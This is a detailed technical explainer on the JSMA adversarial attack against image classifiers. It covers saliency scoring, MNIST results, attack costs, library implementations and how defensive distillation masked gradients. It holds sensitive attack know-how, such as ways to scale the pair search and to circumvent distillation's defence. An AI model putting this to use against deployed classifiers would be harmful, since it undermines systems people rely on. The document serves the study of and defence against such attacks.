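But changing f2 alone would have been enough, because it gives logits of 2.5 for A, 3 for T and 0.6 for C. The score rules out f2 because C's increase of 0.6 outweighs A's decrease of 0.5, even though C is too far behind to matter. The search starts with f4, the feature that helps T least against A, because f4 greatly lowers a class that was already losing. Weighting each rival class's derivative by that class's probability, as Combey and colleagues do, would put f2 first.

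Scoring in pairs brings f2 back into consideration:

| Pair | Effect on T | Effect on A and C together | Score | T's gain on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f2 and f4 | +2.5 | −2.4 | 6.00 | 3.1 |
| f1 and f4 | +1.4 | −3.4 | 4.76 | 2.4 |
| f2 and f3 | +1.8 | −1.9 | 3.42 | 3.8 |
| f1 and f2 | +2.9 | −0.8 | 2.32 | 4.3 |
| f1 and f3 | +0.7 | −2.9 | 2.03 | 3.1 |
| f3 and f4 | +0.3 | −4.5 | 1.35 | 1.9 |

All six pairs pass, although two of the four features fail alone. The attack chooses f2 and f4, leaving A at 2.4, T at 3.5 and C at −1.8. It succeeds in one round but still makes two changes, because it tests the label only after changing both features. The ranking is also still a poor guide to which pairs raise T most relative to A, since the best pair by that measure, f1 and f2, comes fourth.

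The unnecessary change to f4 comes from the pairing rather than the score. Whenever the smallest possible number of changes is odd, an attack that always changes two new features makes at least one unnecessary change. One extra pixel matters little in an attack that changes 32, but here it doubles the count. The original loop doesn't check for unnecessary changes, but the attacker could often undo the extra one by restoring each feature of the final pair in turn and classifying the result again. In the example, restoring f4 leaves T ahead of A by 3 to 2.5.

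### Pairs in the probability version

If the attacker uses probabilities instead of logits, pair search becomes much simpler. Since $b_i = -a_i$ for every feature in that version, $\beta_{pq} = -\alpha_{pq}$, and the score of any pair that passes is

$$-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta_{pq} = (a_p + a_q)^2$$

Both conditions now require only that $a_p + a_q$ be positive. Among positive sums, the largest sum has the largest square, and it comes from the two largest derivatives, so the best pair is the top two features in the single-feature ranking. The attacker can find them in one pass through the list, without comparing any pairs. For the decreasing attack, the best pair is the two features with the most negative derivatives.

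The original reason for using pairs disappears when the attack uses probabilities instead of logits. On logits, a feature can raise both the target and the other classes' total, and a partner can compensate for the second effect. No feature can raise both on probabilities, because probabilities sum to one. Pair search on probabilities is therefore single-feature search with two changes per Jacobian instead of one. It needs about half as many rounds, but it chooses the second feature using derivatives from before the first one changed. It can also change a feature that can lower the target's probability. If only one remaining feature has a positive derivative, say 0.3, and the next best has −0.1, their sum is still positive, so the attack changes both.

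In the four-feature example, the derivatives of T's probability are about 0.25 for f2, 0.18 for f1, 0.13 for f3 and 0.07 for f4, the same order as T's gains on A. A single-feature search on probabilities chooses f2 and stops after one change, the minimum. Pair search chooses f2 and f1, so it still changes one more feature than necessary.

In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a user reports that the library's attack cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 90% to 20%, even though it appears to leave out the other classes' derivatives. Another commenter suggests that the missing terms may be negligible in many applications, but if the detector outputs probabilities, the attack could work without those terms being small.

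## What the first experiments on handwritten digits found

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. Their version had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, each followed by a pooling layer, then a layer of 500 neurons and a softmax over the ten digits. They trained it on the 60,000 MNIST training images, and it classified 99.41% of the test images correctly.

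The first experiments used ten images, one of each digit, and set no limit on the number of changes. The attack succeeded on all 90 combinations, making the network classify each digit as each of the other nine. The easiest took one round and changed 2 of the 784 pixels (0.26%), while the hardest took 54 rounds and changed 108 (13.78%). On average, the attack changed 4.06% of the pixels. It also started from an all-black image, once for each target digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result is recognisably the target digit, which suggests that the saliency map can find pixels that affect what people see as well as how the network classifies the image.

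### The 270,000 attempts

For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images each from MNIST's training, validation and test sets. They attacked every image nine times, once for each wrong digit, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They turned each selected pixel fully white and changed at most 14.5% of an image's pixels, a limit they chose after finding that higher limits hardly raised the success rate.

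| Source of the images | Success rate | Pixels changed in successes | Pixels changed in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |

Overall, 97.10% of the attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 per image. The attack worked as well on images the network had been trained to classify as on the test images.

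The average over all attempts is higher because failed attempts reached the limit on changed pixels. If each failure changed 112 pixels, though, that average should be about 4.3%. Papernot and colleagues report 4.44% and don't explain the small difference.

Papernot and colleagues also made 9,000 attempts with the decreasing map, which turns pixels black. Only 64.7% succeeded, with an average change of 3.62%. They suggest that removing pixels reduces the image's information entropy, which makes it harder for the network to extract the information it needs to classify the image. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it. Losing information might explain why a network misclassifies an image, but a targeted attacker needs the network to choose a particular wrong digit, and that may require evidence for that digit.

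Another, simpler reason may be that most of a digit image is already black, so an attacker has far fewer pixels to darken than to brighten. The darkening attack can also waste changes on pixels that are already black, just as the brightening attack can on white ones.

The lower average of 3.62% for darkening leaves out the 35% of attempts that failed, so it doesn't show that darkening requires fewer pixel changes. If those failed attempts reached the same 112-pixel limit, the average over all attempts would be about 7.4%, compared with 4.44% for brightening.

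### Which digits were hard to attack

Papernot and colleagues broke down the 90,000 attempts on test images by starting digit and target digit. Attacks were easy starting from a 1, 7 or 9 and hard starting from a 0, 2 or 8. The digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets, while 1 and 7 were very hard. Combinations with low success rates also tended to need more changes when the attack did succeed, and attacks aimed at 1 needed the most.

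Part of this pattern probably arises because the attack can only add white pixels. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so an attacker can build other digits from it, but can't remove the loops of an 8 to make a 1. The digit 9 fits this explanation less well, since it was easy both to start from and to reach. The same breakdown for the decreasing attack would help test the explanation, because 1 should then be an easier target.

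Papernot and colleagues looked at how the class probabilities changed during the attack. For the hard combinations of starting digit and target, it took more changes before the starting digit was no longer the most probable class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of changes for every combination. They link this to the network's confidence, which is higher for some digits than for others. This helps explain why some starting digits are harder than others, but not why some targets are, because the network's initial confidence in an image doesn't depend on the target.

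### Two measures meant for defenders

To help a defender find the most vulnerable classes, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of each combination of starting digit $s$ and target $t$. They ran the attack with several different caps on the number of changes. Cap number $k$ gives a success rate $r_k$ and an average distortion $d_k$, the percentage of pixels changed. Plotting distortion against success rate gives a curve, and hardness is the area under it:

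$$H(s,t) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=2}^{K} (d_{k-1}+d_k)(r_k-r_{k-1})$$

The experiments used nine caps on distortion between 0.3% and 38.3%, with 9,000 attempts at each cap, or about 100 for each pair of original and target digits. If a pair has success rates of 20%, 60% and 100% at average distortions of 2%, 4% and 6%, its hardness is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, where each term multiplies a rise in success rate by the mean of the distortions before and after it.

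The formula's weakness is that it covers only the success rates the attack reaches. Suppose another combination has success rates of 0%, 10% and 30% at distortions of 2%, 6% and 10%. It's clearly harder to attack, but its hardness is only 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.0. This matters little when the attack eventually succeeds on nearly every image, as it did for most digits here. On a more resistant network, a defender would also need to look at the success rates.

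Measuring hardness also means running the attack thousands of times. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, adversarial distance, to predict it from the first saliency map alone. For an image $X$ with $M$ features, it is

$$A(X,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\,i : S(X,t)_i > 0\,\}$$

Adversarial distance is the share of features with a saliency score of zero. A value near 1 means that almost no feature meets both conditions of the saliency map, so the attack should be difficult. A defender could calculate it for each image to identify vulnerable inputs before an attack. Papernot and colleagues also tried more complicated predictors, including some based on second derivatives, but found this simple measure accurate enough.

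The paper's evidence is that the average adversarial distances, calculated from 1,000 samples and counting pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, follow a pattern across the digits similar to that of the hardness values. The paper doesn't report how strongly the two are correlated. The main advantage of adversarial distance over hardness is that it can be used to predict how difficult an individual image is to attack, but the averages can't show how accurate those predictions are.

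Adversarial distance depends on how many features pass, not on how much changing each one can affect the output. If only one of 784 pixels had a positive score, the distance would be 0.999, even if changing that pixel alone was enough to fool the network. In the previous section's four-feature example, two features score zero, so the adversarial distance is 0.5 for single features, but all six pairs pass, so it is 0 for pairs. You can't tell from either number that changing f2 alone is enough.

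Papernot and colleagues then define a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets, which rates the network by its most vulnerable case. They note that an average could replace the minimum. Both versions depend on JSMA's conditions for choosing features, so a network with a high value may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### The same attack on other networks

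The 97% success rate comes from a single trained network. Combey and colleagues later ran JSMA with the same cap and step size on two LeNet networks of their own, attacking only images that the network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded much less often on the more accurate network than it had on the original, and almost as often on the less accurate one.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used JSMA to attack a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks with a small $L_\infty$ distance. They allowed JSMA to change up to 15% of the pixels.

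| Network | Test accuracy | Images attacked | Success rate | Average pixels changed in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' LeNet | 99.41% | 30,000 | 97.1% | 32 |
| Combey and colleagues' more accurate LeNet | 99.49% | 9,949 | 87.3% | 44.6 |
| Combey and colleagues' less accurate LeNet | 98.94% | 1,000 | 96.7% | not given |
| Network that Sharif and colleagues attacked | 98.8% | 75 | 91% | 38 |

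JSMA failed almost four times as often on Combey and colleagues' more accurate network as on their less accurate one. The average pixel counts for successful attacks leave out these failures, so they understate how much harder the more accurate network was to fool. If every failure used the full 112 pixels, the average over all attempts on that network would be about 53 pixels, compared with about 35 in the original experiment.

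Combey and colleagues say their results don't contradict the original ones, because their main network is better than the one Papernot and colleagues used. But test accuracy alone can't explain the difference in results. The original network misclassified only eight more images per 10,000 in testing than the more accurate of Combey and colleagues' two networks, yet JSMA succeeded on it far more often. Sharif and colleagues' network was the least accurate of the four, and JSMA still failed on 7 of 75 images, although with so few images the measured success rate could be several points too high or too low.

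Accuracy on the training images differs more. It was 99.98% for Combey and colleagues' more accurate network, 99.34% for their less accurate one and 98.93% for the original. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly may be more confident in its answers, so the attack has to overcome a larger lead. This would match what Papernot and colleagues saw with digits their network classified confidently, but it is a guess, because the networks may differ in other ways.

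The original accuracy figures are also slightly odd, because test accuracy was higher than training accuracy, and networks usually do better on the images they trained on. If Papernot and colleagues accidentally swapped the two, their network's training accuracy would be 99.41% and its test accuracy 98.93%, almost exactly matching the 99.34% and 98.94% of Combey and colleagues' less accurate network.

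Whatever the cause, two networks of the same basic design can give JSMA success rates nearly ten percentage points apart. A researcher who claims that a new attack beats JSMA should therefore run both attacks on the same trained network rather than compare the new one with the published 97%.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

This variation between networks also affects how to interpret the first attempt at a defence. Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. If they measured both changes against the main experiment, JSMA still succeeded about 90% of the time, changing about 43 pixels on average instead of 32.

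They describe this analysis as preliminary, and one retrained network isn't enough to show that the adversarial examples caused the improvement. The success rate fell by less than it differed between Combey and colleagues' two networks, neither of which had been trained on adversarial examples.

Combey and colleagues' own retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. They trained three new networks, each with 20,000 extra images from a different version of the attack. JSMA's success rate fell from 87.3% to between 76% and 78% on all three, and the average number of changed pixels in successful attacks rose from 44.6 to between 54 and 56. The retrained networks still classified about 99.3% of the test images correctly. Retraining therefore seems to help, but JSMA still usually succeeded.

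### What people saw in the altered images

To check that people could still read the altered digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The researchers report 349 participants, but the three groups in the study had 74, 184 and 203 people, a total of 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

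The group of 74 saw unaltered images and named the correct digit 95.3% of the time. The group of 184 saw images in which the attack had turned pixels white. They were right about 90% of the time when it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time when it had changed more. Even below that threshold, people made mistakes about twice as often as they did on unaltered images.

Papernot and colleagues grouped the images by distortion, and their highest group ran from 14.29% to 100%. The drop in readability to 71% in that group could come mainly from images with far more changes than the attack's budget allows, so the study doesn't show a sudden drop at 14.29%.

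The group of 203 saw images with different step sizes. They named the correct digit 95% of the time overall, but only about 90% when the attack moved pixels by the full range. With steps of up to 0.7 in either direction, they did about as well as on unaltered images. An attacker who wants the digit to stay readable might therefore prefer smaller steps, although these require changing more pixels.

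Papernot and colleagues conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the study didn't test this. Someone can notice white specks around a 4 and still correctly call it a 4. Papernot and colleagues also found that the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for adversarial images than for normal ones, so it could be used to detect them. They caution that this might not work in other settings.

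*Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) gives some evidence that JSMA's changes are relatively easy to notice. It scores several attacks on how visible their changes are, and JSMA does worst on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, JSMA averages 80.34, compared with 44.78 for the paper's own attack. This evidence is weak because the same researchers designed both the measure and the attack that did best. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of the standard pixel distances, including $L_0$, matched human perception.

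Whether people still see the same digit depends on which pixels are changed, not only on how many. Sharif and colleagues showed one group of people unaltered digits, another group JSMA images and a third group images that a member of their team had edited by hand to fool both people and the network. People named the original digit 95% of the time for the unaltered images and 97% for the JSMA images, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, but only 3% of the time for the hand-edited images. Yet the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels on average, 4.48% compared with 4.90% for JSMA.

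Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues automated this kind of editing in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Their method finds a training image of a different digit that closely matches the original after a small rotation, shift or change of size, then copies parts of that image onto the original to make it look like the other digit. It changes about 26 pixels on average, fewer than JSMA's 32. In a test with 40 people, these edits changed the digit people saw in 55% of the images.

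A network that ignores every change of up to 32 pixels will make mistakes, because some of those changes turn one digit into another. Jacobsen and colleagues found this kind of error in a network that another group had designed to resist $L_0$ attacks. On the images where people saw a new digit, the network agreed with them only 38% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary network.

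## What the attack costs and why it stalls on large images

Most of the computation in each round of JSMA goes into computing the derivatives and searching for the best pair of features. Both steps take little computation on handwritten digits. On large photographs, the search grows so much that Carlini and Wagner couldn't run the attack.

### Two costs in every round

Implementations that compute the whole Jacobian make one backward pass through the network per class, which means ten passes for digits and 1,000 for ImageNet. The saliency score can be computed with only two passes, so a large number of classes needn't slow the attack down.

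The number of features is the bigger problem, because $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs:

| Images | Features | Pairs | Memory for one table of pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 224×224 pixels | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 91 GB |
| ImageNet, 299×299 pixels | 268,203 | 36.0 billion | 288 GB |

The largest images, 299×299 photographs, have 342 times as many features as a digit image but about 117,000 times as many pairs of features. A typical successful attack on a digit scores about 4.7 million pairs over 16 rounds, while a single round on one of these photographs scores more than 7,000 times as many.

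The last column assumes that the code scores all the pairs at once, which is the easiest way to write the search with an array library. The code arranges the derivatives as a row and as a column, then adds the two to get a square table with an entry for every combination. The table includes each pair in both orders and also pairs each feature with itself. At four bytes per entry, the table takes little memory for an image of a digit, but for a photograph it exceeds the memory of most computers.

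### Run times on small images

The original 2015 experiments took less than a second per adversarial example, and building the saliency map from the derivatives was the slowest step. In *Feature Squeezing*, a 2017 paper on detecting adversarial examples, Xu, Evans and Qi timed the CleverHans version on digits and small photographs. Combey and colleagues timed it on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, targeting all nine wrong digits for each image. This took 3,964 seconds one image at a time and about 250 seconds in a batch of 1,000.

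| Source | Images | Hardware | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiments | MNIST | Xeon E5-2680 v3, Tesla K5200 | under 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | MNIST | Core i7-6850K, GeForce GTX 1080 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Core i7-6850K, GeForce GTX 1080 | 8.4 to 13.6 |
| Combey and colleagues, one by one | MNIST | Xeon 6126, Tesla P100 | 0.44 |
| Combey and colleagues, in a batch | MNIST | Xeon 6126, Tesla P100 | 0.03 |

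A CIFAR-10 image has 15 times as many pairs of input features as a digit image, and the attack took 10 to 14 times as long on CIFAR-10. The extra pairs probably explain part of the slowdown, but Xu and colleagues also used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10, which makes the derivatives slower to compute.

Batching made the attack about 16 times faster on the same machine. A batch finishes only when its slowest attempt does, so an attack that usually needs fewer rounds saves little time in a batch. Combey and colleagues' two weighted versions of JSMA were 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than the original when run on one image at a time, but all three took about the same time in a batch.

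The implementation can affect run time even more than the batch size. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. They chose not to publish exact run times for any attack because they wrote some to run many attempts in parallel on a graphics processor and others, including JSMA, to run one at a time. They give only rough ratios. For example, their own $L_0$ attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their improved JSMA.

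An attacker may need only one adversarial example, so speed matters less to them than to a defender who wants thousands for retraining. At the speeds Combey and colleagues reported, 20,000 attempts would take about two and a half hours one at a time, or nine minutes in batches.

### Why the attack has no ImageNet results

Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet they used 299×299 images and estimated that each JSMA step would take $2^{36}$ operations, or about 69 billion. This is roughly 268,203 squared, the number of entries in the square table of pairs, which counts each pair twice. They report a 0% success rate on ImageNet for both the logit and probability versions of JSMA.

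The search would have been slow but possible for a single image. At a billion pairs a second, one round would take 36 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 410 pixels on average to reach a random target class on ImageNet. If JSMA needed only 410 feature changes, it would take 205 rounds, or about two hours per image. Running it on all 1,000 images in their test set, with one target each, would take 85 days. A graphics processor could shorten this greatly, because scoring a pair takes only a few additions, comparisons and multiplications.

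Memory is a more immediate obstacle. When Xu and colleagues tried JSMA on 224×224 ImageNet images, their machine ran out of its 64 GiB of memory. A single table of pair scores for an image that size would take 84 GiB if the code builds it in full. A program could avoid this by scoring the pairs in blocks and keeping only the best pair found so far.

Xu and colleagues left JSMA's ImageNet results blank, which is more accurate than reporting a score of 0%, because readers could take a zero to mean that the attack ran and failed. JSMA's zero doesn't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that earlier attacks do worse on harder tasks because the models are more complex. The size of the pair search depends on the number of features, so it would be just as large for a very simple model with 268,203 inputs.

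Carlini and Wagner considered dropping the pair search, but say that JSMA's success then "falls off dramatically". They don't give a figure or say which images they tried. Such a drop is plausible for the logit version, since few single pixels meet both conditions of the saliency map.

The 0% score on ImageNet is harder to explain for the probability version, which can find the best pair without comparing pairs. That version could therefore have run on ImageNet without any shortcut that changes which pairs it picks. It might still have failed, for example by needing too many changes, but we can't know that from the 0% score because the search never ran.

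The ImageNet result shows a limit of exhaustive pair search on logits, not of greedy selection in general. Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack is also greedy, but it removes unhelpful pixels instead of adding helpful ones, and it succeeded on every ImageNet image they tried.

### Searching fewer pairs

Even on logits, an attacker can find the best pair without scoring every pair. Suppose two other features each raise the target more than feature $p$ does and also lower the other classes' total more. Then $p$ can't belong to the best pair, because at least one of those two features isn't $p$'s partner, and replacing $p$ with it improves both sums and therefore the score.

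The attacker needs to pair only those features for which at most one other feature has both a larger effect on the target and a larger decrease in the other classes' total. To find them, the attacker sorts the features by their effect on the target, largest first, then goes down the list, tracking the two largest decreases so far. The attacker keeps a feature if its decrease is at least as large as the smaller of those two.

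If a feature's effect on the target class were independent of its effect on the other classes, about 25 of the 268,203 features would remain on average, leaving about 300 pairs instead of 36 billion. In practice more would remain, because features that raise the target often raise the other classes too. In the worst case, any feature that is better than another on one measure is worse on the other, and this method removes nothing.

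Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, tested a simpler shortcut that can miss the best pair. They were building a website that generates adversarial examples while the user waits, so they wanted a faster JSMA. Their version ranks features by their effect on the target and considers only pairs with at least one member in the top $k$. This reduces the number of candidate pairs from about $n^2$ to about $nk$.

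They ran both searches on the 10,000 MNIST test images with four caps on the share of pixels changed. The pruned searches took the first member of each pair from the top 10%, 15%, 20% or 30% of the features. The table leaves out the 20% setting, whose times were almost the same as the others'.

| Cap on changed pixels | Success, full search | Success, top 10% | Success, top 15% | Success, top 30% | Seconds, full search | Seconds, pruned searches |
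|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 58.3% | 61.3% | 63.8% | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| 15% | 82.4% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| 20% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 0.81 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| 25% | 87.9% | 82.6% | 87.1% | 90.1% | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

With the top 15%, the pruned search succeeded almost as often as the full search, except at the tightest cap. It ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, a little less than the twofold speedup Norton and Qi claim in their summary.

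It isn't clear that pruning caused the speed-up. Going from the top 10% to the top 30% triples the number of candidates, yet the time hardly changed. Norton and Qi suggest that the search takes little of the total time on images this small. If so, cutting the candidates further shouldn't save much either. Their code may have been faster than the CleverHans code they compared it with. They suspect that differences between the two programs explain why their pruned search sometimes succeeded more often than the full one.

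The shortcut, as Norton and Qi tested it, also wouldn't help much on ImageNet. They describe $k$ as a small constant, but in their experiments it is a percentage of the features, so the number of candidates still grows with the square of the number of features. The top 15% of 268,203 features gives about 10.8 billion candidates, a little under a third of the full search. Keeping $k$ at 118, which is 15% of a digit's pixels, would give a manageable 32 million or so. But they tested only digits, so their results don't show how often such a narrow search would succeed on photographs.

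### How attack libraries run the search

Most researchers use a library's version of JSMA instead of writing their own, so the library's defaults affect many published results. Torchattacks, the Python package from the adversarial-attacks-pytorch project, scores pairs using logits and builds the full square table. So does MindArmour, a security library for the MindSpore deep-learning framework, according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma*, although it uses whatever the network outputs, which may be logits or probabilities. Both attack one image at a time, even when the user supplies a batch, and both move features by their full range by default. Their limits on the number of changes are very different:

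| Library | Default limit | Most features it can change on MNIST | Most features it can change on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 10% of features | 80 | 308 |
| MindArmour | 1,000 rounds | 784 | 2,000 |
| CleverHans | 100% of features | 784 | 3,072 |

The original experiments allowed 112 pixel changes per digit, so none of these defaults reproduces them. In Norton and Qi's tests, raising the cap from 10% to 15% of the pixels increased JSMA's success rate from 65.8% to 82.4%. A defence tested against Torchattacks with its default settings may therefore look stronger than it is.

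Torchattacks also chooses a target if the user doesn't. It picks the class after the image's label, or class 0 if the label is 9. Someone who expects an untargeted attack therefore gets a targeted one, which is usually harder. The rule is also written for ten classes, so on ImageNet the default target would always be one of the first ten.

MindArmour's code doesn't stop a feature from pairing with itself. Such a pair counts both of the feature's derivatives twice, so its score is four times the feature's own. When that score is the highest, the attack changes one feature in that round instead of two. If the network outputs probabilities, this happens in almost every round, because no pair can have a larger sum than the top feature paired with itself. MindArmour then runs a single-feature search, which avoids the unnecessary second change that pair search can make.

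Neither Torchattacks nor MindArmour checks whether any pair has passed. If every score is zero, both select the first entry in the table, which pairs the first feature with itself, and turn the top-left pixel of a digit image white. If there is still no passing pair, the image stops changing and the program repeats the same calculation until it reaches its limit, which could take hundreds of rounds with MindArmour's default.

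As written, neither program is suitable for large photographs. Torchattacks builds an extra table just to exclude features paired with themselves. On most systems that table uses eight bytes per entry, so it would need 575 GB for a 299×299 image.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's JSMA may avoid the problem. If the GitHub commenter mentioned earlier is right that it leaves out the other classes' derivatives, it needs only one backward pass per round and no pair table, even on ImageNet.

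## Defensive distillation and why the attack seemed to fail

In November 2015, Papernot and colleagues posted both JSMA and a defence against it, called defensive distillation. The defence cut the attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* showed that three small changes to the attack's formula made it work again. The defence had made the network's gradients useless to JSMA without removing the adversarial examples, a fault that researchers call gradient masking.

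### Training on another network's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce the large network's class probabilities. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted to make the second network harder to fool, not to reduce computation.

An ordinary training label is hard, which means that it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0. A soft label spreads the probability out. For a badly written 7, it might give 0.6 to the 7 and 0.4 to the 1. The softmax temperature $T$, which divides every logit, controls how far the probability spreads:

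$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 10, the earlier example's logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 100, the three probabilities are almost equal.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run that network on its training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
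3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new inputs.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to help because hard labels make a network overconfident. If a 7 looks like a 1, its hard label trains the network to give the 1 no probability, while a soft label also shows that the two digits look alike. They argued that a network trained on soft labels fits its training images less tightly, and so behaves more consistently on nearby images, including adversarial ones. But they also pointed out that the second network's training error is lowest when it reproduces the first network's probabilities exactly. Perfect training would therefore make the second network no more robust than the first, so any improvement must come from imperfect training.

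They also argued that training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. With a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the derivative given earlier for a probability gains a factor of $1/T$, so raising $T$ shrinks every entry of the Jacobian if the logits stay the same. The attacker faces a network running at a temperature of 1, but Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist, since changing the temperature after training doesn't change the weights. They added that this needed further formal analysis.

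The weak point is the assumption that training at a high temperature leaves the logits unchanged. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. The slopes of the logits grow in proportion, which cancels the factor of $1/T$. When the temperature returns to 1, the large logits enter the softmax undivided.

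### JSMA as the yardstick

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They took 100 test images from each collection and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, with a limit of 112 changed features. This gave 900 attempts for every temperature:

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
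| Distilled, $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, $T=2$ | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| Distilled, $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, $T=10$ | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distilled, $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, $T=50$ | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| Distilled, $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The last MNIST figure corresponds to four successes in 900 attempts. The defence reduced accuracy by at most 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10.

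They also tried simpler soft labels that give the correct class 0.9 for every image. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time on a network trained with these labels. They concluded that distillation works because its labels carry information about which classes resemble each other. But temperature explains the result equally well, because the network trained with the simpler labels had no high temperature to inflate its logits.

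Two other measurements seemed to confirm that the distilled networks were more robust. Without distillation, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average derivative below $10^{-40}$, but after distillation at a temperature of 100, 7,908 did. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around its inputs. They also estimated how many features an attacker must change to reach the easiest wrong class. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at a temperature of 20. An average this close to the attack's limit of 14.29% suggests that the attack reached that limit on nearly every image, so it gives little idea of how many changes a better attack would need.

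Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation would not start an arms race. They thought existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network, so they did not see how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt. Carlini and Wagner disproved this claim.

### How the gradients vanish

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled network on MNIST at a temperature of 100 and compared its logits with those of an ordinary network. The average $L_1$ norm of the logits was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. With logits that large, softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and every other class almost exactly 0.

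The three-class classifier from earlier shows what this does to the probability version of JSMA. Its logits are 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and the attacker wants B. Raising feature 1 changes the three logits at rates of −2, +3 and +1. By the formula given earlier, the derivative of B's probability is

$$0.245 \times (0.665 \times 5 + 0.090 \times 2) \approx 0.86$$

where 5 and 2 are the rates at which B gains on A and on C. Now multiply all the logits by 100, which multiplies their slopes by 100 as well. A's probability is 1 for all practical purposes, and B's is $e^{-100}$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$. The derivative becomes

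$$3.7 \times 10^{-44} \times (1 \times 500) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-41}$$

Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep full precision only down to about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Smaller values lose digits, and some hardware treats them as zero. The smallest positive value the format can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. If the attacker targets class C, whose logit is 200 below A's, C's probability of $e^{-200}$ is far too small to store, and both it and its derivative round to zero.

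The attack's formula makes the rounding worse. The probability version scores each feature by the square of its derivative, so B's derivative of $1.9 \times 10^{-41}$ gives a score of about $3.5 \times 10^{-82}$, which also rounds to zero. The same happens to any derivative below about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$, so an attack that multiplies in 32-bit arithmetic can lose its scores while the derivatives are still usable. This may help explain why a temperature of only 5 stopped most of the attempts on MNIST. A class with a probability of $10^{-6}$ has a logit about 14 below that of the top class. If distillation multiplies that gap by 5, the class's probability falls to about $10^{-30}$, which is large enough to store in 32 bits, but its square rounds to zero.

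When every score is zero, JSMA has no basis for choosing a pixel. But the network still contains the information the attacker needs, because B's logit rises relative to A's at a rate of 500. Differentiating the logarithm of B's probability, as Combey and colleagues later did, gives about 500 for this feature instead of $1.9 \times 10^{-41}$.

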